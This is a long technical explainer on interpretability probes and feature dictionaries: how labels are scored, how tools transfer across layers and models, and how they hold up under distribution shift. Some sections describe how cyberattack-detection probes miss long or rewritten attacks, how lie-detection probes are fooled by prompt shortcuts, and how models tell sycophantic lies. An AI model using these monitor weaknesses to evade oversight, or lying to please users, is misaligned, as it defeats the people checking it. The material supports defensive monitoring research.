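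Kendall's rank correlation between the dictionaries' rankings by label score and by steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This measure is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the dictionary with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and absent in the densest, though each of these groups had only 15 dictionaries.

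To find the features that steer best, Wang and colleagues then strengthened each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and chose the features with large changes. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. The rank correlation between a dictionary's label score and its gain in steering score from this selection was −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067.

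They conclude from this that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively, but that doesn't follow, because the gain is a percentage of the starting score. A dictionary that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gains only 100%, although it steers better both before and after. If dictionaries with good labels start higher, their percentage gains will tend to be smaller. The study also compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether a feature with a high-scoring label will steer better than another feature in the same dictionary. Label scores seem to be a weak guide to choosing a dictionary for steering, and individual features still need to be tested.

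### A checking procedure

Running these checks on a random sample of about 200 features would cost about $12 at Paulo and colleagues' prices for Llama 3.1 70B. This assumes five detection tests per feature, each run once with the real label and once with a shuffled label, for a total of 2,000 tests.

1. Shuffle the labels among features and change nothing else. Balanced accuracy or AUROC should fall to about 0.5, and correlation to about 0. If it doesn't, the scorer is getting its answers from somewhere other than the label.
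2. Look for the best rule that ignores the label. Try the number and position of the marks, the position of the strongest token and the order of the texts, and report the best result beside the scorer's. If a rule beats guessing, rebuild the test by cutting texts at random positions and copying the marks for silent texts from activating ones. The start marker must stay in place when activations are recomputed. When Chen left it out, the new activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the stored ones, compared with 0.98 when it was included.
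3. Repeat the test with at least five random draws of texts, and report the ICC and the overlap between top-10 lists. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice what chance would give. Averaging helps. If the errors are independent, the average of m draws has an ICC of m × ICC/(1 + (m − 1) × ICC), so five draws would raise 0.18 to 0.52.
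4. Add near misses, such as texts about grape juice for the wine feature, after checking whether the feature fires on them. Report these results separately from those on random silent texts.
5. Intervene on the feature if anyone plans to steer with it or to claim that it causes some behaviour. Strengthen it and remove it, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. Do the same with random directions at a similar strength, and have the judge try shuffled labels too.
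6. Have people read a random sample of labels, including low-scoring ones. They should see activating texts from the whole range of strengths mixed with silent texts and near misses, and predict which ones activate the feature before they see the answers or the label's score. Fifty labels are enough for a rough estimate. If readers find that 10 of the 50 are wrong, the share of wrong labels in the whole dictionary is probably between 11% and 33%.

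## Moving to other layers and other models

A researcher who has a good probe for French at layer 12 of a model may want one at layer 20, in the chat version of the same model, or in another company's model. The procedure, the fitted weights and the labels could each carry over.

The procedure is the easiest part to move because it requires only access to the new model's activations. It consists of the texts and their classes, the pooling rule, the settings to try, and the prompts for the explainer and scorer. The researcher repeats the layer sweep, since the best layer may differ, and fits again.

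Fitted weights can be reused on another layer or model only if the new activations have the same number of entries and the directions still stand for the same properties. Software raises an error if the number of entries differs, but not if the directions stand for something else. Every layer of one model's residual stream has the same width, so a probe trained on layer 12 always produces scores at layer 20, even if those scores are meaningless.

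A label stays accurate only if the feature still fires on the same kind of text or, if the label describes an effect, still has that effect. A newly trained dictionary also has its own numbering, so if feature 4021 was about wine in the old dictionary, feature 4021 in the new one will almost certainly be about something else.

### What changes between layers

Take the French probe with weights (1, −0.75) and give it a constant of −0.5. A French text at (1, 0) scores 0.5, and an English text about wine at (0.6, 0.8) scores −0.5. Later layers can spoil this in several ways:

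- Scale. An English text with one French name in it might sit at (0.3, 0) and score −0.2. If all activations are twice as long at layer 20, it scores 0.1 and the probe flags it. The order of the texts is the same, so the AUROC doesn't change and only the cut-off needs fixing.
- Added content. A layer in between might add (0, −1) whenever the next word is likely to be a name. An English text of that kind then scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is a false alarm.
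- Rotation. If the layers in between turn everything by 90 degrees, French moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and scores −1.25. A text with none of these properties scores −0.5, so the probe now ranks French texts below it.

Refitting the probe deals with all of these as long as the property is still linearly readable. If the training examples are still available, refitting takes seconds and needs no new text, so there is rarely a reason to do anything else.

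### Translating weights with a linear map

Dictionaries take hours to train, and sometimes a probe's training examples are private or lost. It can then make sense to translate the weights. The researcher runs the same text through both layers (or both models), pairs up the activations x and x′, and fits

x′ ≈ Ax + c

by least squares. This requires no classes, so any text will do.

Steering vectors, which are added to activations, and probes, which are used to read them, translate differently, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose the map leaves the first entry alone and doubles the second. Wine moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.6), and a steering vector for wine should move with it. But the French probe's second weight has to be halved, taking the probe from (1, −0.75) to (1, −0.375), so that wine still scores zero. Doubling that weight instead would give (1, −1.5), and a French text about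 wine, now at (1.6, 1.6), would score −0.8 before the constant is added.

In general, A translates directions that write to the activations, while weights that read from them need a second map, fitted from x′ back to x. If that map is x ≈ Bx′ + e, the translated probe has weights Bᵀw and constant b + w·e. A dictionary needs both maps because its encoder reads and its decoder writes. When the map is a pure rotation, directions and weights transform the same way.

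### Matching features

Labels can move between two existing dictionaries if their features correspond. The usual method compares decoder directions. It pairs each feature at one layer with the feature at the next layer whose direction has the highest cosine similarity, and keeps the pair only if each is the other's best match and the similarity passes a cut-off such as 0.7. A useful follow-up check is whether the two features fire on the same tokens.

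The cut-off matters because every feature has a best match, even if nothing at the next layer resembles it. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) lists pairs of features from neighbouring layers with their labels and a similarity score. The table shows a few of these pairs.

| Similarity | Feature at the earlier layer | Feature at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Particular brands, mainly HTC | Computer brands and components |
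| 0.46 | "Cant" or "cantonment" | "Cantonese" |
| 0.31 | Words for totals | Names of universities |
| 0.29 | Strong opinions or beliefs | The word "thought" before a number |
| 0.13 | Hats | University names and academic terms |

Only the top pair looks like one property that has become slightly broader. The second pair shares a spelling and little else, and around 0.3 the score no longer seems to track whether the labels are related. (Some of the labels may be wrong, of course, which would make a good match look bad.)

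Failed matches are also weak evidence that the model has changed anything between the layers, because changing only the random seed used to train a dictionary changes many of its features. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries that differed only in seed shared about 30% of their features. Unless the seed is controlled, dictionaries for neighbouring layers differ in both seed and layer, and either could lower the match rate. The right baseline is the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds.

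### One dictionary for several layers

Training one dictionary on several layers at once avoids the matching problem. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) argues that separate dictionaries for each layer take a lot of compute, often contain redundant features, and leave users to work out which one to consult.

A multi-layer sparse autoencoder uses one encoder and one decoder for the activations from every layer, processing each activation separately. Feature 4021 then has the same direction at every layer, so a researcher can see which layers it fires at. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports reconstruction error and model loss comparable to those of single-layer dictionaries. For Qwen3-8B, one dictionary would replace 36, a large saving in size.

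Rotation should be a weakness, because a property whose direction changes between layers no longer fits one fixed direction and may need several features. To test this, the researchers passed the activations through a tuned lens, a set of learned maps that convert each layer's activations into the form the last layer uses. If rotation had been splitting properties across several features, each feature should then have fired at more layers. The researchers were surprised to find no obvious increase. The layers' features may therefore differ mostly because of what the activations contain, rather than a change of coordinates, although the tuned lens corrects for rotation only roughly.

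Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, give each feature a separate direction at every layer but only one strength per token:

f = σ(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + b), x̂ⱼ = Dⱼf + cⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activation at layer j and Dⱼ holds the features' directions there. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for all the layers. A feature can now rotate, and if it is absent from the early layers, its directions there can shrink to nothing. In exchange, a crosscoder has as many weights as a full set of single-layer dictionaries of the same width, and the encoder needs every layer's activation before it can calculate a single strength. That makes it a tool for tracing how features develop. For monitoring one layer, an ordinary dictionary is simpler.

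### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a linear map from each layer to the model's output. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it as an improvement on the logit lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix W_U directly to a middle-layer activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates.

The J-lens first measures how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t changes the final layer's activation at t and every later token t′. It averages these effects into one matrix,

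J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

over positions and 1,000 prompts. The reading for an activation h is then softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)), a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose J_ℓ maps (1, 0) to (0, 2), and the rows of W_U are (0, 1) for "vin" and (1, 0) for "the". If we ignore the normalisation, the logit lens decodes the direction (1, 0) as "the", which scores 1 while "vin" scores 0. The J-lens applies J_ℓ first, so it decodes the same direction as "vin", which scores 2 while "the" scores 0.

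Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say from its role in one particular text. But the average summarizes the direction's effects, so it reflects computation in later layers as well as the change in coordinates between layers. For example, a direction for France could get a high score for "Paris" because later layers look up the capital. The method also covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

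The J-lens may need a lot of data and a suitable model. In an informal replication on GPT-2, with up to 150 texts instead of 1,000, it ranked the correct answer lower than the plain logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Some positions also contribute very noisy gradients to the average, which is a known problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and learns to discard the bad groups. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their preliminary tests it more reliably showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. Neuronpedia provides ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

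### Fixed neurons and drifting features

Researchers can use the J-lens to ask whether a vector means the same thing at different layers. Neurons suit this question because each one always writes the same vector into the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, read these output vectors with the J-lens and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. If a vector that promotes "John" at layer 28 also does so when added at layer 15, the later layers treat it the same way wherever it enters.

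They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, which agrees with the Goodfire results on how many neurons have one main function. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its published label, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't include "John".

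There is evidence that learned features change from layer to layer. In *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, Henry (2026) tracked the directions that separate 17 concepts, such as negation, from their opposites. These directions rotate over several layers while the concepts form, then settle.

Both findings can be true. Suppose layer 5 adds (1, 0) to French texts and layer 12 adds (0, 1) to the same texts. The difference between the class means is (1, 0) from layer 5 to layer 11 and (1, 1) from layer 12 on, so the French direction turns by 45 degrees at layer 12. But the (1, 0) from layer 5 is still in the stream, and each vector means what it meant before. A dictionary would probably learn one feature before layer 12 and a different one from layer 12 on. The multi-layer autoencoder result is consistent with this, since correcting for coordinates did not make features persist across more layers.

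This explanation fits the results, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. The neuron study also doesn't justify moving a probe between layers, because it is about how single vectors affect the output, while a probe's score depends on the whole activation, including whatever later layers have added.

Henry's results can help in choosing the layer at which to intervene. In 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept, removing a concept's direction at the layer where it had settled suppressed the concept more than removing it at the layer where the separation was clearest. For negation in GPT-2-XL, 31% of the separation survived removal at the settled layer, compared with 59% at the layer of clearest separation. In Gemma models, the settled layer was the better choice in only 44% of cases. Removing a direction at a later layer may also look more effective simply because the model has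 fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept.

### From a base model to its chat version

Chat models are base models with further training, so most of the base model's structure should survive. In 2024, researchers trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on activations from the middle of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, then tested each dictionary on both models. The table leaves out tokens with extreme activations. The last column gives the rise in the model's loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation.

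| Dictionary from | Used on | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

Applying a base model's dictionary to the chat model, which is what most people need to do, lowers explained variance by 0.08 and worsens the loss by only 0.02. But the dictionary uses a quarter more features per token, so some properties of the chat model probably have no feature of their own. Applying a chat model's dictionary to the base model worsens the loss by more than twice as much.

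The extreme tokens were less than 1% of the total, but the dictionaries failed on them badly enough to spoil everything downstream. This may partly explain why Tawfeek's base dictionaries for Gemma 4 failed so badly on the instruction-tuned model. But extreme tokens can't fully explain the failures in every model. On the first Gemma 2B, dictionaries did not transfer between versions even with the extreme tokens removed, and the researchers found that chat training had changed that model's weights unusually much. Further training on the chat model can rescue a base dictionary that fails, as it did for Tawfeek.

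Reconstruction doesn't show which features changed their meaning, but a crosscoder can help if it is trained on activations from the base and chat models instead of from two layers. It learns a vector for each feature in each model, and a feature whose base-model vector is near zero appears to have been introduced by chat training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sparsity penalty can make features falsely appear to be new in the chat model.

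The mechanism is the same shrinkage that affects ReLU dictionaries. Suppose a property adds a vector of length 1 in the chat model and one of length 0.15 in the base model. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 shortens each reconstructed vector by up to 0.2, leaving lengths of 0.8 and 0. The feature then appears exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker form of it. Minder and colleagues found that BatchTopK, which has no such penalty, largely avoids the problem.

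Neurons have an advantage here because fine-tuning doesn't renumber them. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, including some with planted backdoors, with the same neuron in the base model, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Neuron labels should therefore be a reasonable starting point for a fine-tuned model, though a neuron may now fire in new situations while still writing the same output.

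### Joining different models

Two models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, so weights from one can be used in the other only through a map between the two. Researchers call this model stitching, and it was unreliable at first. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes an attempt to join two GPT-2 models of different sizes to classify film reviews. Only three of 11 runs beat guessing, and those three were about 70% accurate.

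Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had much more success with maps between residual streams. They trained a dictionary on a small model, translated it and used it as the starting point for a larger model's dictionary, which then took up to 50% less compute to train. Translated probes and steering vectors recovered most of the performance of ones made for the target model, in some cases without further training.

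The saving is smaller if the small model's dictionary doesn't already exist, because someone has to train it as well as the map. Features for meaning and structure also transferred noticeably differently, so an average score can hide a group of features that did not transfer. The models came from the same family and shared a tokenizer, a limit that *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* acknowledges. Pairing activations is harder when the tokenizers differ, since one model may split "Bordeaux" into three tokens and the other into two.

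Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, get around this by using only the last token of a fact's subject. They joined 12 base models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, in 20 pairs. The procedure was:

1. Collect facts that both models recall, such as capitals and authors, and record both models' activations at the last token of the subject.
2. Subtract each model's mean activation, and find the rotation R that best aligns the donor's activations with the recipient's.
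3. Set the scale s so that the rotated activations have the same overall spread as the recipient's own.
4. Take the donor's activation z for "France" and put μ_recipient + sR(z − μ_donor) in place of the recipient's activation for "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is".
5. Check whether the recipient answers "Paris".

The rotation gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases, ranging from 34% to 46% across the pairs. Random and shuffled rotations did so in at most 2.2% of cases. Inserting the recipient's own activation for "France" worked only 55% of the time, so the rotation's success rate was about three quarters of the achievable rate.

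More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, a regularised form of least squares that can stretch as well as rotate, did significantly better in one pair and worse in 11. Shortened activations were probably much of the problem. A least-squares map limits its errors by predicting values close to the average, which shortens the activation and gives the recipient a weaker signal. When Cheng and colleagues restored the length, ridge regression was better in four pairs, worse in three and not clearly different in the rest. The shortening would barely affect a probe once its cut-off was reset, but it's worth checking the length of a translated vector before using it for steering or swaps.

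This is strong evidence that unrelated models arrange the subjects of simple facts in similar ways. Combining a rotation fitted from model A to model B with one fitted from B to C works almost as well as fitting one directly from A to C. But the test covers only facts that both models get right, at one token and at layers chosen to transfer well. It doesn't show that a probe for sarcasm or a dictionary's rarer features would still work after translation.

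In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent make a rougher comparison of the J-lens directions for 4,096 common tokens in different models. The measure depends only on how the directions relate to one another, so rotating them doesn't change it, and identical arrangements score 1. Two separate fits for one model scored about 0.997, while different models at similar depths scored 0.5–0.7. If that holds up, no rotation can make the directions in two different models match exactly.

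### A test before reuse

A translated tool should face two competitors on the same held-out data from the target: one refitted there and a random direction. If their scores are T for the transferred tool, F for the refitted one and R for the random one, the share of the achievable gain that transferred is

(T − R)/(F − R).

For AUROCs of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.55, this is (0.80 − 0.55)/(0.95 − 0.55), or about 63%. The random score should come from many random directions, say 100, each with its sign chosen on validation data, as it would be for a real probe. This score can be well above 0.5 when a few directions dominate the activations. For a dictionary, the equivalent scores are explained variance and the rise in loss at the same L0, with one of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries as the lower bound.

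It also helps to refit the probe on 10, 20, 50 and 100 target examples to see how many it needs to outperform the transferred one. If it needs 20, the transfer saved the work of finding 20 examples, which may be a lot for rare misbehaviour but almost none for French text. The cut-off must be chosen again on target data whichever probe is used.

Labels need a separate check, because a dictionary can reconstruct the new activations well even when some of its features fire on different text. One way to check them is to draw 50 features at random, collect new activating and non-activating texts from the target model, and score the old labels by detection on both models. If a label scores well on the source model but poorly on the target, its feature has changed. If none of the 50 labels fails, the failure rate for the whole dictionary is probably below about 6%. If many fail, new one-pass labels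 are so easy to generate that the old ones are worth saving only where someone has tested them by hand or with an agent.

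## Moving to other tasks and kinds of text

A probe or dictionary can fail on a different kind of text, even when the model and layer stay the same. A French probe trained on parliamentary debates may not work on chat messages, and a feature labelled on web pages may fire on something else in medical records. Researchers call this change in text a distribution shift.

### How to read a transfer table

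A transfer table for probes has a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. This invented example gives AUROCs for French.

| Trained on | Tested on speeches | Tested on novels | Tested on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Novels | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chat | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Each row shows one probe's scores on different kinds of text, and each column compares training sets for one kind of text. The diagonal shows scores on held-out examples from each probe's training source.

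The speech probe has an excellent diagonal score but is nearly useless on chat. If every French speech in the data opened with "Monsieur le Président", the probe could detect the greeting instead of the language. The held-out speeches would open the same way, so the shortcut would work on them too, and testing on more of these speeches would not reveal it. A high score within one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on another.

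The table need not be symmetrical, since a probe may transfer better in one direction than the other. Novels lack that shortcut, so a probe trained on them has to rely on the language itself, which also works on speeches.

A score of 0.1 would mean the probe tracks something negatively correlated with the property in the new text. Reversing the probe's sign would raise the score there to 0.9 but make the probe fail on the old text.

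### From short prompts to long ones

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported tests of their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts unlike the training data. The training set had about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The long test prompts ran to roughly a million tokens, most of them harmless code. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts each detector flagged and the percentage of attacks it missed. The harmless multi-turn conversations were about security, which makes them hard to tell from attacks.

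| Detector | Flagged, short | Flagged, long | Flagged, multi-turn | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 75.4 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 |
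| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

The mean-pooled linear probe misses 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, and the attention probe does little better on long ones. Both probes dilute the signal from a short passage in a long text, as in the earlier pooling example.

Rolling attention takes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest. It missed 3.0% of long attacks, and 1.7% when the researchers instead used each attention head's highest single-token score at test time. A version with 20 heads rather than ten missed 5.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, so 3.0% and 1.7% differ by only three prompts.

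The moving-average row shows a simpler fix, which applies a different pooling rule to a linear probe trained with the mean. This probe catches nearly all long attacks but flags three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. One of the variants that take a plain maximum misses no long attacks but flags 82% of ordinary long prompts.

The linear probe's weakness probably comes partly from its training settings, which the researchers had tuned for larger probes. On a group of standard classification datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. But better training would not stop the mean from diluting a short passage.

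On those datasets, where training and test texts come from the same source, the plain attention probe was among the best, with a median of about 0.98. A reader could not tell from this result that the probe would miss 88% of long attacks.

No detector was best on every kind of prompt. Among attacks altered to escape detection, the rolling attention probe missed 2.4% of those altered in publicly known ways, but 42% of those that a language model had rewritten for the test. Flash missed 9% and 21%, respectively.

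An attention probe trained on long prompts instead missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources, as noted earlier. Changing the pooling rule gave nearly the same miss rate with training on short prompts alone.

### Cut-offs and cascades

For each probe, Kramár and colleagues chose the cut-off that minimised

Σwᵢeᵢ / Σwᵢ

on validation data, where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

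These weights affect the results a lot. When the researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the rolling attention probe flagged only 0.2% of short ordinary prompts but missed 10% of long attacks. Raising the weight to 5 increased the false alarms to 0.7% and reduced the missed attacks to 3%.

The validation prompts deliberately differed from the test prompts. All the short ordinary traffic in the test was about coding, but none of the ordinary traffic used to set the cut-off was. Tuning a cut-off on text just like the test set shows how the probe performs when the kind of text stays the same, which it rarely does after release.

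A cascade uses two cut-offs: prompts that score below the lower one pass as harmless, prompts above the higher one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. The researchers combined their rolling attention probe with Flash, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. The best combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone and passed about 8% of cases to Flash, though an appendix puts the share at about 3%. At 8%, the cascade costs about a twelfth as much as sending everything to Flash. A cheaper setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

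The gain is uncertain because the researchers found the best combination by trying cut-offs on the test data, and the error ranges of most settings overlap. A cascade helps only when the probe's score falls between the two cut-offs. If a million harmless tokens pull an attack's score far below the lower one, the cascade never sends the prompt to Flash. It therefore needs a pooling method that keeps the attack's score from falling that far.

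### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Lie detection is a harder case, because it is less clear what the datasets have in common. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected statements of five kinds:

- Definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical, such as the boiling point of water.
- Logical, such as what follows from "if A then B".
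- Fictional, such as who carried the Ring in Tolkien.
- Ethical, such as whether it was wrong to do something.

Logistic regression probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations, averaged over the model's answer, had an AUROC above 0.95 within each of the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truths.

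They then added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. Each case had a control in which the same expert preferred the model's original answer. For inverted lying, they asked the model for statements from a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie.

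Probes trained on ordinary truth scored only about 0.55 on both, while a probe trained on inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds. In that probe's training data the true statements were the lies, so a probe that picked up some literal truth would rank ordinary statements backwards.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some directions that work for every kind of truth and others that work for only one or a few, and that training on one kind may not find the general ones. The result is good evidence that a general direction exists for these datasets, but it is not evidence that the probe will detect a new kind of lie, because every dataset it was tested on was also in its training data. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend making the training data as diverse as possible without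 assuming that it covers everything.

They also found a way to explain which probes transfer. The usual cosine similarity between two probes' weights predicted transfer poorly (R² = 0.56). A version that takes the test data's covariance Σ into account predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B).

The weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to disagree. If the two activation entries are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1, the corrected value is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The weights differ only on the second entry, which varies too little to affect the scores much.

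The corrected value is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicts transfer, as expected, since a probe that agrees with a good probe will usually be good too. Calculating it requires a probe trained on the target dataset, and therefore class labels for that dataset, but anyone with those labels could just measure the AUROC.

Chat training seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. These probes used stronger regularisation than the ones above, and in two pairs of Qwen models the drop appeared only with that setting. So a truth probe that works on a base model needs another test on the chat model, even if the layer and the questions are the same.

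### Lies told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked what such probes do when a model plays a character who believes false things. They gave three models 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal citizen of Orwell's *1984*, with about 100 questions each. For every question, they collected one correct answer from the ordinary assistant and one false answer in character, 8,916 responses in all. A false answer counts as a lie here if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, whatever the character believes.

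A probe could pass this version of the test just by detecting the character prompt, because every false answer follows one and no true answer does. The researchers therefore ran a second version that placed both answers after the same character prompt. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one. The last column comes from a separate test of whether the probe confuses truth with following instructions.

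| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Facts stated after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
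| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Only the first two of the earlier probes that had done well kept their scores. The two whose scores collapsed were trained on data in which the prompt before the answer reveals the class, unlike the data for the first two. The training data don't fully explain the difference, though, because another probe, trained by a different method on almost the same instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell only from 0.92 to 0.82.

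In the instruction test, the model gets a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in the wrong format, "(13)", and the false one is in the right format, "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes scored well below 0.5, so they ranked the false answer in the right format as more truthful than the true answer in the wrong format. The one exception had its sign reversed on other tests too. A model's answers are usually true when they follow instructions, so a probe trained on ordinary data can easily confuse truthfulness with following instructions.

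This may also explain the results for inverted lying, where true statements disobey the prompt. If a probe responds partly to truth and partly to obedience, the two responses would offset each other and leave a score near 0.5.

Two further tests separated truth from an answer's probability and from a character's private beliefs. Several earlier probes also failed these tests, and all the earlier probes failed at least one of the three.

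von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on plain statements, negated statements and questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly. Its perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, since its training data were designed to pass them. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is much better evidence, because it had seen no such characters in training. On all three models, it never fell below 0.90 with either kind of prompt.

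There are probably more shortcuts to find. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The study also covers only single questions, but a real model may drift into a character over a long conversation.

### When perfect transfer proves little

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports results for probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that were trained to detect lies about 12 facts in geography, science or history. When the probes were trained on one subject and tested on another, the AUROC was 1.000 in all six pairings.

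However, every lie came from the same role-play template, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected the template would also score 1.000 in every cell, whether or not the model has a general representation of deception. The table varies the subject but not these formats, so it can't show whether the probe detects deception or the template. The score was also at least 0.965 at every layer tested, which fits the template explanation because the prompt's wording can be decoded from the earliest layers.

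Nyoma acknowledges the problem and suggests training on one format and testing on another. In a related experiment that changed the format and the model family at once, the average AUROC was 0.821. This is well above chance and a better estimate of what transfers than 1.000.

### Transfer that stops where it should

A probe for a general property should work on new examples of that property and fail on other properties that tend to occur with it. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested both. For 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, they trained difference-of-means probes on 40 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, each dataset covering one construction, and tested every probe on all 40.

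A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled classes, and by at least five percentage points. At the final token, the success rate ranged from 8% of pairings in the smallest Pythia model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out pairings within the same area of grammar lowered the success rate by only about two points on average.

The probes were still more accurate within one area of grammar than across areas, on average by 6.6% at the final token and 14% at the word where the sentence goes wrong. Probes also transferred better between datasets with similar vocabulary and sentence lengths, but this similarity explained only part of the result.

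The success rate for transfer to datasets about other properties, such as whether a sentence is true or an event is plausible, was 11%, compared with 56% between grammar datasets. When Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. So the probes apparently detect something close to grammaticality and, to a small extent, general acceptability.

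However, a probe can count as successful when it is right only 56% of the time. The study shows that grammatical errors of many kinds share a direction, which is enough to answer its question about language models, but one of these probes would not make a reliable grammar checker.

### Dictionaries on unfamiliar text

A feature dictionary can lack features for the properties that matter in new text, because it has a limited number of features and training uses them for whatever is common in the training data. It can't learn the wrong class, though, because nobody chooses which features it learns.

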